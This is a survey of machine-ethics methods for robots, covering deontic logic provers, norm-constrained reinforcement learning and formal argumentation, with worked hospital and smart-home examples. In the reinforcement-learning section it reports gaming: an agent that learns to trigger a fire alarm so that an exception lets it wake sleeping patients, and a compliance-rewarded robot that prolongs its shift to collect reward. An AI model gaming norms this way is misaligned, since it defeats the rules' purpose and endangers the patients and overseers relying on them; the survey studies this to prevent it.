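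According to Bringsjord and colleagues, one can establish that software deserves trust only by running it on test cases or by proving that it will behave as expected. Tests are unreliable because software can pass every trial and still fail in the next case. A robot might work ten thousand night shifts without switching off anyone's life support, then do so when two rare circumstances coincide. A proof covers that case if its premises describe both circumstances. Proof therefore reduces what tests have to establish, but engineers can support some of the premises, such as "if the sensor reports a pulse, the patient has one", only by testing.

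### Two robots on a night shift

The main example, from 2006, is set in an intensive care unit in 2020. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but should gradually come off it as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but has extreme pain that only a very expensive drug can control.

R1 could end H1's life support without authorisation, to provide organs for five people who will soon die without them. R2 could delay H2's medication to save money for a struggling hospital. Bringsjord and colleagues call these actions "term" and "delay". They rank the four possible outcomes with symbols, because numbers might suggest that the ranking has to be utilitarian.

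| H1's life support | H2's medication | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps it on | R2 gives it | +!! (best) |
| R1 keeps it on | R2 delays it | − (bad) |
| R1 ends it | R2 gives it | −! (very bad) |
| R1 ends it | R2 delays it | −!! (worst) |

Standard deontic logic has no place for agents, so they use John Horty's logic of what agents ought to do. Here [R1]p again means that R1 sees to it that p, and ⊙[R1]p means that it ought to. The overseers have four candidate codes, which Bringsjord and colleagues label J, J\*, O and O\*. (Here O names a code and is not the operator for obligation.)

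- J is a harsh utilitarian code for the first robot: J → ⊙[R1]term.
- J\* extends it to the second: J\* → J ∧ ⊙[R2]delay.
- O is a common-sense code for the second robot: O → ⊙[R2]¬delay.
- O\* extends it to the first: O\* → O ∧ ⊙[R1]¬term.

For each code, the overseers ask the prover whether the best outcome follows.

| Code | Outcomes it leaves open | Does +!! follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | −! or −!! | No |
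| J\* | −!! | No |
| O | +!! or −! | No |
| O\* | +!! | Yes |

The codes J and J\* rule out the best outcome. O is compatible with it but contains no rule for R1, so nobody can prove that H1 will stay on life support. The proof for O\* is short:

1. Suppose that O\* is in force.
2. O\* gives ⊙[R1]¬term, and it also gives O.
3. O gives ⊙[R2]¬delay.
4. The robots meet these obligations, so [R1]¬term and [R2]¬delay.
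5. Together these give +!!.

The overseers should therefore install O\*. People wrote both the codes and the ranking, so the logic only connects the two. Critics object that the logic adds no moral content of its own.

The original proposal requires a robot to check individual actions during the shift, but the example only tests whole codes before the shift begins. Under code O, R1 couldn't prove that ending life support is permissible or that continuing it is, so it would have to stop and ask. H1 would presumably be safe in the meantime, but only because her machine keeps running by default.

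### The assumption that robots obey

Line 4 of the proof needs a premise that is not in any of the codes. Bringsjord and colleagues call an obligation stringent if an agent ought to see to it that it has the obligation, and they assume that the robots always meet stringent obligations:

⊙[R]⊙[R]p → [R]p

Although the codes state only ordinary obligations, with a single ⊙, the assumption applies to them because every ordinary obligation is also stringent in Horty's semantics. What an agent ought to do at a given moment does not depend on what it then does, so the obligation is already settled, and anything settled counts, trivially, as something the agent ought to see to. The assumption therefore amounts to saying that the robots do whatever they ought to do.

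Without the formula, the proof stops at line 3, and we would know only that R1 ought to keep H1 alive, not that it will. Bringsjord and colleagues compare the formula to a well-known theorem about necessity, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. But the formula is not a theorem of Horty's logic, in which agents can fail to do what they ought. Engineers have to supply it by building robots that act on the prover's results.

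The assumption also makes it impossible to describe a robot that fails. If a fault in R1 switches off the life support while O\* is in force, the premises contradict the facts, and the prover can derive anything from the two together. R2 might then prove that it ought to delay the medication.

Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord had already implemented the example in 2005. Readers can reproduce it with an ordinary first-order theorem prover by encoding the deontic operators as function symbols, so that a formula about obligation becomes an object that other formulas can describe.

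### Broken duties, speed and missing codes

Bringsjord and colleagues end with three worries about their own method. The first is that people who work with the robots will break their obligations. The method describes robots that never do wrong, and it does not cover situations that are already bad. They illustrate the problem with Chisholm's four sentences about the surgeon, and report that they are trying to mechanise logics that can handle such cases.

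They also worried about speed, because more expressive logics take longer to reason with. But they expected the ethical code and the description of the world to total at most about four million formulas, since ethical codes are fairly short. They cited 2004 work as evidence that provers could already handle sets of about this size quickly enough.

The number of formulas may matter less than what they express, because quantifiers can make a prover's search endless. The hospital example has no quantifiers, but Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that Asimov's first law needs them. In their partial formalisation, for every robot, every human and every state of affairs that would injure that human, the robot ought to see to it that this state of affairs does not come about.

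Finally, the method cannot help if humans are unable to formulate a code. Bringsjord and colleagues recommend that nobody build robots for life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can express the governing principles in clear English or another natural language. This rule seems sensible, but it may exclude more than they intended. If W. D. Ross was right that there are no general rules for weighing duties, then nobody can write a complete code in advance even for cases where a patient refuses medication.

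### Beliefs, intentions and conflicting reports

The Rensselaer group later developed what it calls cognitive calculi, which have operators for what agents know, believe, desire and intend. One of them, the deontic cognitive event calculus, adds obligation and a way to describe how events change the world. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* describes a four-layer system of ethical reasoning for small humanoid robots called Nao. The top two layers use versions of this calculus.

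Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, used the calculus for a program that guards a gun. Their code includes the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle about acts with both good and bad effects. In their version, an act satisfies the doctrine under these conditions:

- the act is not forbidden in itself;
- its good effects exceed its bad ones by some set amount;
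- the agent intends only the good effects;
- the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
- the agent would rather not have had to act.

They left the last condition out of the formalisation because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have been the case.

In one simulation, a man tries to shoot innocent people. The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, proves that this is forbidden because it would deprive a victim of every future goal. It finds no proof that the doctrine of double effect permits the shot, so the gun locks. In the other simulation, someone shoots the attacker to save four police officers. ShadowProver proves that double effect permits this, and the gun stays unlocked. ShadowProver took less than a second on a laptop for the first simulation and three seconds for the other.

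These times are encouraging, but the program was given everyone's intentions as input. A real system would have to infer them from what it observed, and the researchers list knowledge of a person's intentions among their requirements. The first simulation also locks the gun if it fails to find a proof. In a logic this expressive, the search might never end, so a real gun would need a time limit, and an officer whose justification took too long to prove would be unable to fire.

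Proofs also need consistent premises, but a robot's sources may conflict. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) imagine soldiers deciding whether to destroy a former hospital that terrorists may be using. A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside. A low-altitude drone malfunctions and reports that a person is both inside and not inside. Radar then detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. After the low-altitude drone is repaired, its view through a window shows that they are civilians with a car engine.

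An adjudicating program must decide whether the attack would do enough good to satisfy the doctrine of double effect. It gives a claim more weight when more sources support it. At the end, both drones' reports count against the attack and the radar's report counts in favour, so the program concludes that the attack is not permissible.

This verdict is right, but partly by luck. One of the two reports against the attack comes from the drone that failed to notice two men in the building. The drones support the same conclusion for incompatible reasons, but the program counts them as agreeing. The researchers say the program judges the strength of each source's argument, but in this scenario its levels of belief depend on how many sources take each side. They had implemented only part of the reasoning in ShadowProver and had not finished putting it into a robot.

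### A planner that departs from its orders

Other researchers have built norms into planners without requiring a proof of each action. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) simulated a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones. A user orders the vehicle to rescue a particular victim. It can carry two people, each victim must be picked up within 45 units of time, and driving into a hazard zone breaks a norm.

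They compared five agents on the same 1,000 random maps. The results below are for a version in which crossing a hazard zone takes no extra time.

| Agent | Avoids hazards? | Stops for other victims? | Share of assigned victims rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | No | If this raises utility | 0.633 |
| Deontic | Yes | No | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | If this raises utility | 0.507 |
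| Dutiful | Yes | If this raises utility and the assigned victim can still be rescued | 0.811 |

The dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.54 people per map, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, and neither ever entered a hazard zone. In a second version, each move into a hazard zone took five extra time units. The amoral agent's rate of assigned rescues fell to 0.726 because its direct routes were now slow. The deontic and dutiful agents' rates hardly changed.

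The utilitarian agent does badly partly because it scores its actions too early. It adds 50 points for each victim on board and subtracts 100 for each death, but it calculates the score for the moment just after it would have picked up the extra victim. If the assigned victim would die later because of the detour, the score omits that death. A utilitarian planner that scored the whole mission would count it.

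The strict norm can also lead to fewer rescues. When hazards cause no delay, the deontic and dutiful agents fail to rescue about 19 in every 100 assigned victims, all of whom the amoral agent saves. Some of these failures may be due to the method, since the deontic agent replaces only its next step and doesn't plan a new route. But none of the agents that follow the norm can consider whether saving a life is worth one trip through a hazard zone.

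The dutiful agent's rule is also quite simple. The agent makes a detour if the extra victim is outside the hazard zones, the assigned rescue remains feasible and utility goes up. Like a clause of the Andersons' principle, the rule is a short list of conditions that must all hold.

### Norms for agents that learn from rewards

A reinforcement learning agent uses trial and error to learn a policy, a rule that selects an action in each state. It aims for the highest total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. Nobody writes the policy down as premises, so a theorem prover has no obvious premises from which to derive a proof.

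One solution is to write the norms in logic and use them to adjust a learning agent's rewards. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues have the designer state conditions in temporal logic, and the agent earns extra reward when its history satisfies them. The agent and the authority that restrains it can describe the world in different terms. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) is closer to the Rensselaer approach, since a separate supervisor judges whether each action complies with the norms and penalizes the learner for violations.

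In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) punish violations instead of rewarding compliance, which avoids an odd side effect. Suppose a robot ought to notify the overseer (n) whenever a patient refuses medication (r). If nobody refuses, the robot complies with this norm all day, so a robot rewarded for compliance might prolong its shift to collect more rewards. The formula for a violation is "at some point r is true and n is not", which is true only if the robot actually breaches the norm. The idea comes from Alan Ross Anderson's version of the reduction, in which something is obligatory if its absence necessarily brings a violation or sanction.

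A small program called an automaton monitors the agent's history for violations, triggers the punishment for each one and then resets to detect the next. This allows for contrary-to-duty obligations, because an agent that has broken one norm can still avoid a second punishment by doing the next best thing. The approach also handles exceptions and deadlines.

Choosing the size of the punishments is difficult. If ignoring a refusal lets the robot finish its round early and earn 10 points, a punishment of 4 still leaves it 6 points ahead. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, a 2025 follow-up by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, treats each norm as a separate objective and gives an algorithm that calculates sufficient punishments from a ranking of the norms. A designer can also switch off a norm by setting its punishment to zero, without retraining the agent.

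They prove that if every state offers some action that is best for all the norms at once, some policy minimises the violations of every norm. When norms conflict, the ranking determines which to favour. This guarantee is weaker than the one Bringsjord and colleagues wanted in 2006, because it concerns the expected number of violations under an optimal policy, and that minimum may be more than zero. However, a violation does not make the whole theory inconsistent.

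In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out that if some risk of breaking the top norm is unavoidable, an agent with a strict ranking may ignore its task and all the other norms just to reduce that risk slightly. They trained neural networks to play the arcade game Pac-Man under norms, in a maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. They let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a marginal loss on a higher one, and report better performance overall. The algorithm that calculates punishments does not work on problems of this size, so they search for suitable values by sampling. Their agents' treatment of norms is closer to Ross's view of duties, in which one duty is generally weightier than another but does not always override it.

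In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) keep norms out of the robot's rewards. A care robot might earn rewards for quickly reminding someone to take her medication, helping her shower and making breakfast. But she may expect her shower before breakfast and her medication after, except on fasting days, which is hard to capture in a reward. Makarova and Abbas state such norms in a deontic logic of the "seeing to it" kind, as constraints that the robot's policy must satisfy. One constraint they tested required the robot to have at least an 85% chance of reaching a goal without first entering a hazard.

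Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint. It then visits each state and changes the action there if the new one yields more reward and passes a check on the probability of success. It requires the probability that each action will lead to each state, so it is closer to planning with a known model than to learning from experience. On a test model with four states, it found the best permitted policy. On one with six states, it got stuck on a policy that no single change could improve. Adding random changes helped, but under the hazard constraint it still found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. Each test took less than a fifth of a second.

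A theorem in the paper implies that every intermediate policy satisfies the constraint, but the check as printed doesn't ensure this. Suppose the robot must have at least a 50% chance of reaching its goal. From the start, it gets to a corridor half the time and to a dead end otherwise. In the corridor, a safe action always leads to the goal, while a more rewarding one does so half the time. The algorithm accepts the riskier action because it checks only the chance of success from the corridor, which is 50%. The chance of success from the start is then only 25%. Recalculating the chance from the start before accepting each change would solve the problem.

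A learning agent can also obey every norm and still defeat the norms' purpose. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) supervises learning agents with advisors that use formal argumentation to decide whether a norm applies in a given context. While developing this system, he noticed that agents could learn to game the norms, which he calls norm avoidance. For example, a robot might be forbidden to wake sleeping patients unless the fire alarm is ringing. If it would finish its round sooner with everyone awake, it could learn to set off the alarm. The exception would then apply, and the robot could prove that waking the patients was permissible.

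## The case for robots that weigh arguments

A robot that has to prove its actions permissible needs a consistent code, so someone must remove every conflict between norms before the robot starts work. Formal argumentation leaves the conflicts in and computes which arguments a reasoner can accept together. In the standard version, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung set out in 1995, an argument is acceptable if it can be defended against every counterargument.

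### Arguments and attacks

An abstract argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which attack which. One can draw it as a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack. It is abstract because it ignores the content of the arguments and uses only the arrows.

A small framework can represent the medication refusal. Let N be the argument for notifying the overseer, R the argument for respecting the refusal, and H the argument that a refusal is not decisive when the harm is this great. N and R attack each other, and H attacks R.

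A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if none of its members attacks a member. It *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. {H} defends N because H attacks R, the only attacker of N. A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. {N, H} is admissible, and so is {N}, since N itself attacks R. {R} is not admissible, because H attacks R and R does not attack H.

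Dung defined several kinds of extension, which differ in how much they accept:

- A *complete* extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- The *grounded* extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

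Every stable extension is also admissible, because any argument that attacks one of its members lies outside the set, and the set attacks every argument outside it.

The grounded extension is easy to find by hand. We accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject every argument that these attack, and repeat with the arguments that remain. Here nothing attacks H, so we accept H and reject R. That leaves N without an attacker, so we accept N too. The grounded extension is therefore {N, H}, which is also the only complete, preferred or stable extension.

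### The Nixon diamond

The kinds of extension differ when two arguments are evenly matched. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not. Let A be the argument that Nixon was a Quaker and therefore a pacifist, and B the argument that he was a Republican and therefore not a pacifist. A and B attack each other. The example is called the Nixon diamond after the shape of its diagram, which has Nixon at the bottom, "Quaker" and "Republican" at the sides and "pacifist" at the top.

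With two arguments there are only four sets to check:

| Set | Conflict-free | Admissible | Complete | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| {A} | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| {B} | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| {A, B} | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The empty set is complete because it defends neither argument. It is the smallest complete extension, which makes it the grounded one, so a cautious reasoner draws no conclusion about Nixon. {A} is admissible because A attacks B back, and the same goes for {B}. A bolder reasoner can therefore accept either argument, but not both. Logicians call an argument *credulously* accepted if it belongs to at least one extension of the chosen kind, and *sceptically* accepted if it belongs to all of them. Under preferred extensions, A and B are each accepted credulously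 but not sceptically.

Preferred and stable extensions agree here, but they differ when an odd number of arguments attack each other in a circle. Suppose a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a. Defending a against c requires b, the only argument that attacks c, but a and b conflict, so {a} is not admissible. The same reasoning rules out {b} and {c}. The empty set is then the only admissible set, so it is the only preferred extension, and there is no stable extension. Every finite framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but a robot that relied on stable extensions might sometimes have no extension to act on.

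Without argument H, the refusal case has the same structure as the Nixon diamond. The robot then gets no recommendation from the grounded extension and two conflicting ones from the preferred extensions. Computing extensions can't resolve a conflict between equally matched arguments. Somebody has to add another argument, a ranking or a weight, and the proposals for moral machines differ mainly in which of these they add.

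### Arguments built from assumptions

Dung's framework doesn't specify where arguments come from. Assumption-based argumentation (ABA) builds them from a formal language, a set of rules, a set of assumptions, and a contrary for each assumption. An argument is a deduction that uses the rules to reach a conclusion from some of the assumptions. It attacks another argument if its conclusion is the contrary of an assumption that the other argument uses. Nothing can attack a rule directly, so a designer who wants a rule to have exceptions adds an assumption to its conditions.

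*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* gives a medical example. A care robot brings medicine to a patient who is at high risk without it, and she refuses. The two assumptions are that the robot should respect autonomy and that it should act beneficently. The rules are:

1. The patient refuses the medicine.
2. Her risk is high.
3. If her risk is high and the robot should act beneficently, it gives the medicine.
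4. If she refuses and the robot should respect autonomy, it does not give the medicine.
5. If it gives the medicine and she refuses, the contrary of "respect autonomy" holds.
6. If it does not give the medicine and her risk is high, the contrary of "act beneficently" holds.

If the robot assumes beneficence, rules 2 and 3 lead to giving the medicine, and rules 1 and 5 then lead to the contrary of autonomy. If it assumes autonomy, rules 1 and 4 lead to withholding the medicine, and rules 2 and 6 then lead to the contrary of beneficence. Each assumption therefore supports an attack on the other. This is another Nixon diamond, with one stable extension for giving the medicine and one for withholding it. If the patient has not refused, we delete rule 1, and neither attack is possible. The robot can then accept both assumptions and gives the medicine.

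### Attacks that fail

In 2003 the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon proposed using values to break ties. In a value-based framework each argument promotes a value, and an *audience* is a ranking of the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's. The extensions are then computed as before, using only the attacks that succeed.

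In the refusal case, N promotes the patient's welfare and R promotes her autonomy. For an audience that ranks welfare higher, R's attack on N fails and N's attack on R succeeds, so {N} is the only preferred extension. For an audience that ranks autonomy higher, it is {R}. Neither audience has made a logical mistake. An argument is *objectively* acceptable if every audience accepts it and *subjectively* acceptable if at least one does. Bench-Capon treated truth as a value that every audience ranks first, so that nobody can dismiss a fact because it favours the side they oppose.

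If values are strictly ranked and each circle of attacks involves at least two values, the procedure for the grounded extension accepts or rejects every argument. Somewhere in each circle, an argument attacks another whose value ranks higher. That attack fails, so no circles are left.

But a fixed ranking of values still gets one of the eldercare robot ETHEL's two encounters wrong, because the two differ only in what is at stake. If welfare ranks first, ETHEL calls the nurse too early. A designer can prevent this by adding a factual argument that attacks the argument for calling the nurse, for instance that a short delay would do no harm. The framework therefore needs arguments about how much is at stake as well as a ranking of values.

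### The cost of deciding what to accept

A computer can find the grounded extension in polynomial time. Alcaraz reports an average of 6 milliseconds for a framework of about 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks, using an ordinary laptop processor and the programming language Python. The bolder kinds of extension are harder:

| Question | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this argument in at least one extension? | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
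| Is it in every extension? | Polynomial | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this set an extension? | Polynomial | coNP-complete | Polynomial |
| Is there an extension that isn't empty? | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |

For an NP-complete question, a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes", such as an admissible set that contains the argument, but every known method for finding such evidence takes more than polynomial time in the worst case. For a coNP-complete question, it can quickly check evidence for a "no" instead. Yannis Dimopoulos and Alberto Torres proved most of these results in 1996. In 2002, Paul Dunne and Bench-Capon added the result for the hardest question, which is whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension. A counterexample would be a preferred extension without the argument, but even checking that a set is preferred is difficult, because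 it requires ruling out every larger admissible set. Computer scientists call this class of questions Π₂ᵖ and believe it is harder than NP.

Listing the extensions can also take a long time because there may be many of them. Twenty unrelated Nixon diamonds have 2²⁰ preferred extensions, more than a million.

The same questions are about as hard for ABA frameworks like the medical one, in which no rule has an assumption as its conclusion. In value-based frameworks, deciding whether some audience accepts an argument is NP-complete, and deciding whether all audiences do is coNP-complete. A robot with a single ranking of values avoids both problems if no cycle of attacks involves only one value.

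These worst cases hardly matter for a disagreement about one patient's pills, which might involve a dozen arguments, but they could matter for a robot that had to combine a hospital's rules with a legal code and the wishes of fifty residents.

### Why researchers want robots to argue

One reason to build robots that weigh arguments is that ethical guidance is often inconsistent. A hospital manual, a statute and a patient's wishes come from different people, and even one person's norms can conflict. In Dung's framework, unlike in classical logic, a conflict normally affects only the arguments connected to it, so a robot with contradictory norms about visiting hours can still work out whom to give painkillers. Stable extensions are an exception, because an unresolved odd circle of attacks among the arguments about visiting hours leaves the whole framework without a stable extension, including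 the part about painkillers.

Guidance and information are also incomplete, so a robot has to draw conclusions that it may later withdraw. But in classical logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) emphasizes this limitation. It likens decisions to an internal debate in which new evidence can change the outcome, and traces the idea of weighing reasons for and against to Benjamin Franklin.

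This argument is good against standard deontic logic but weaker against its successors, because John Horty's default rules and constrained input/output logic also let a robot withdraw conclusions. Dung showed that several such formalisms are special cases of argumentation. Any advantage argumentation has over them is more likely to come from how it handles several parties and from the record it leaves.

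Several parties have an interest in what a household or hospital robot does, including its users, its manufacturer and the state. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) want each party's reasons to be able to affect the others' conclusions. They do not want to settle disagreements by majority vote, or by always putting the law above the manufacturer's image or the user's wishes above the regulators' guidelines. Alcaraz similarly objects that one party might know something that would have changed the others' minds, and a vote gives it no way to tell them. Which parties deserve a place in the debate is a separate moral question.

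The record of attacks and defences can also serve as an explanation. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) write in *Building Jiminy Cricket* that a regulator may be able to use a formal proof of what a robot will do, but that such a proof is not an explanation for ordinary people. People usually want to know why the robot did one thing rather than another, and they find out by asking follow-up questions. A graph of arguments helps with both, since it contains the case for the rejected action and an answer to each objection. Liao and the Andersons translated the Andersons' own agent into arguments mainly to explain its actions.

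### A house that smells marijuana

Both papers on Jiminy describe an adviser named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. Each interested party has an "avatar" in the machine, a set of norms that the party supplied in advance because nobody can consult parties such as the manufacturer before every decision.

The 2019 version has a smart home with cameras and air sensors. It detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. There are five arguments:

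- A, from the parents: this is bad behaviour, so the house should tell them, and once they know, it should not call the police.
- B, from the law: this is illegal behaviour, so the house should call the police.
- C, from the manufacturer: the house should be good to its customers, so it should not report them unless the law requires it.
- D, from the teenager: if the smoking is for a medical purpose, it does not count as illegal.
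- E, from the sensors: the smoking is recreational.

B and A attack each other, and so do B and C. D attacks B, and E attacks D. Nothing attacks E, so the house accepts E and rejects D. This leaves B tied against A and C. The preferred extensions are {B, E}, which means calling the police, and {A, C, E}, which means not calling them.

Liao and colleagues break the tie with values, but unlike Bench-Capon, they let all the attacks succeed and use the values to rank the finished extensions. The values, from highest to lowest, are legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, being good to consumers, and health. Calling the police promotes legality and health, while not calling them promotes every value except legality.

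They consider two ways to compare sets of values. Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the second, the first contains a value that ranks at least as high. Under the "elitist" principle, the first set is at least as good if the second contains a value that every value in the first matches or outranks. When the values form a single ranking, the democratic principle compares the highest value in each set, and the elitist principle compares the lowest. The democratic principle therefore favours calling the police, because legality outranks everything on the other side. The elitist principle gives a tie, because both sets contain health, the lowest value.

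Under the democratic principle, it makes no difference how many values are on each side or how strongly an action promotes them. If legality ranked highest, the house would call the police about a teenager's trivial offence as readily as about a murder, unless someone added an argument about the seriousness of the offence.

The example also shows a weakness in using the graph as an explanation. According to the graph, the house accepted B because it rejected all of B's attackers, but it rejected A and C because B attacks them. That is circular, as it must be when arguments attack each other and nothing else decides between them. The ranking of values actually decided the outcome. Liao and colleagues include the ranking in the explanation, and a parent who wanted to object would need to start there.

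### A speaker with three masters

The 2023 version replaces the ranking of values with a series of steps, and turns to a ranking of the parties only if the other steps fail. Its example is a smart speaker that records its users and finds evidence of a serious threat to society. The parties supply these norms:

- The law requires the device to comply with the law, and requires anyone doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.
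- The user wants a device that collects data to protect privacy, and wants a device that learns of a serious threat to report it.
- The manufacturer wants a device that detects such a threat to collect data without the users' permission. It also supplies the rule that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

A shared list specifies which duties conflict. For example, protecting privacy and collecting data without permission attack each other. Protecting privacy also attacks reporting the threat, but not the other way round. The advisor moves to the next level whenever the parties' accepted duties still conflict.

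| Level | What the advisor does | What the speaker should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computes extensions for each party separately | Law: comply with the law. User: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data without permission |
| 2 | Puts all the parties' arguments in one framework | Either collect data without permission and report the threat, or protect privacy |
| 3 | Builds new arguments that combine norms from different parties | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report; or collect without permission and report; or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
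| 4 | Adds rules about which party takes priority in which situation | Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report the threat |

The third level, which is the most original, combines the manufacturer's rule about registration with the law's rule about the GDPR. Together they give an argument for complying with the GDPR that neither party could have built alone. In this case the new argument makes matters worse by adding a third option. At the fourth level, the law takes priority over the manufacturer because the device collects data, and over the user because there is a threat. The law's arguments then defeat those for protecting privacy and for collecting data without permission. Once the privacy argument is defeated, nothing attacks the user's other argument, which is for reporting the threat.

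Liao and colleagues also give a variant that the third level resolves. They replace the GDPR norm with a permission *not* to protect privacy, and conclude that the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat. But this result holds only if the permission attacks the manufacturer's argument for collecting data, and under their definitions it does not. Without that attack, the argument for complying with the law loses, and the speaker should report the threat and collect data without permission. The recommendation to obey the law therefore depends on a single attack, and the mistake is easy to miss even in a framework with six main arguments.

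The advisor avoids some of the puzzles of deontic logic by limiting which arguments it can build. An argument can go from facts to a classification, such as "doing business in Norway", and from there to an obligation, but it cannot go from one obligation to another. This blocks the step that caused the contradiction about the surgeon who does not operate. Facts also take priority over obligations, so the advisor discards any obligation that the facts already contradict. This lets the robot focus on what it can still do, but it needs another way to record that somebody broke a rule.

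The 2023 Jiminy is a formal model with proofs and worked examples. Fitting it to an actual agent was outside its scope, and Alcaraz argues that this would be difficult. The advisor has to reason in real time, possibly on a small onboard computer. Anyone who can open the device can read or change the manufacturer's norms. And because the advisor approves actions before the agent takes them, it cannot learn from their consequences, so it may avoid a minor violation now and make a serious one inevitable later. The University of Luxembourg, where two of the designers work, lists two successors, DJ4ME and Dialogue Jiminy.

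### When the robot does not know what the patient wants

Baum and colleagues focus on uncertainty. Their example is a hospital robot with three patients in separate rooms and a battery that runs down as it travels. Patients can send it requests for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. Requests don't include a priority, because patients would be tempted to mark everything as urgent. The robot has only the probability of each task, and must choose between answering the request and recharging.

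A robot that maximised expected utility might leave a dying patient so that it could recharge, if it expected to be needed for several resuscitations later. Some ethicists would object, and even those who didn't might agree that nobody would trust a robot after watching it do this. So Baum and colleagues add moral principles. If the task is high priority, the robot must answer. If the task is low priority and the battery is too low to complete it and return, the robot must recharge. Otherwise it may do either. But the robot cannot apply these principles directly, because it does not know the task's priority.

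Their solution has three steps:

1. For every situation that might be the actual one, and every principle that would apply in it, the robot constructs an argument for the options that the principle permits. The argument's strength is the probability of the situation multiplied by the importance of the principle.
2. For each option, it adds up the strengths of the arguments in favour.
3. It adds the option's expected utility to this sum and chooses the option with the highest total.

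Suppose the robot's battery is low and there is a 10% chance that the request is for resuscitation and a 90% chance that it is for water. If the first principle has importance 100 and the second has 5, answering scores 0.1 × 100 = 10 and recharging 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Adding expected utilities of 2 for answering and 6 for recharging gives totals of 12 and 10.5, so the robot answers. It can then explain that the request might have been for resuscitation and say how much weight it gave this possibility.

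If the chance of resuscitation were only 5% and, for simplicity, the utilities stayed the same, the totals would be 7 and 10.75, and the robot would recharge. Baum and colleagues accept this consequence. They concede that their method gives no strong guarantees, and that nobody could verify that the robot would attempt a rescue whenever there was the slightest hope. For very dangerous systems, such as autonomous weapons, they would let the principles override utility completely.

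A more basic problem is that the third step adds moral strength to utility as if both were measured in the same unit. In ordinary decision theory, doubling every utility does not change what an agent should do. Here it would change the totals in the first case to 14 and 16.5, so the robot would recharge.

The proposal also has little to do with Dung's framework, since its arrows represent only support, not attacks. The robot adds up scores, and the graph records where each score came from. This may well be a good way to explain a decision, but it suggests that a readable record doesn't require attacks and defences. Baum and colleagues report no implementation, and they leave to later work how the robot would turn the graph into an explanation a patient could use.

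### Paying to ignore an attack

The medical ABA example uses weights to handle its tie. It attaches them only to the facts of the case, such as how great the patient's risk is, and does not weigh autonomy against beneficence in general. An attack is as strong as the weakest weighted fact in the deduction behind it. The user can set an "inconsistency budget", and the program may ignore any attack whose weight is within the budget.

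In their example the risk has weight 7 and the patient's refusal has weight 9. Both attacks rely on both facts, so each has weight 7. With a budget of zero there are the same two stable extensions as before. With a budget of 7 there is also a third, which accepts both principles and supports both giving the medicine and withholding it. A robot cannot do both, but the third extension shows how much inconsistency someone would have to tolerate to keep both principles. The program also outputs a weight of 7 for giving the medicine and 9 for withholding it, which the researchers take as a slight recommendation to withhold it. They want a human to make the final decision because they think the machine should disentangle ethical conflicts, not solve them.

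The recommendation depends heavily on the numbers. The patient has a severe condition, rated 0.9, and reduced mental capacity, rated 0.8. The researchers assume that these ratings put her risk at 0.7, but the earlier risk-assessment system they build on gives 95% for a patient with the same two ratings. With that figure, giving the medicine would have more weight and the recommendation would be reversed. It is also unclear why the strength of a refusal and the size of a risk should be on the same scale. A patient with reduced capacity might refuse very forcefully because of her condition, and the program would count this in favour of leaving her untreated.

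The researchers have written a working program in answer set programming, where the programmer describes the conditions a solution must meet and a solver finds it. They have published the code and demonstrated it on examples like this one, but have not tested it on patients' cases or in a robot.

### A taxi that learns from the debate

Of these systems, only the pipeline in Alcaraz's "Pinocchio" thesis has trained an agent. It keeps Jiminy's avatars, but they judge what the agent has just done instead of telling it what to do. The agent learns from their judgements.

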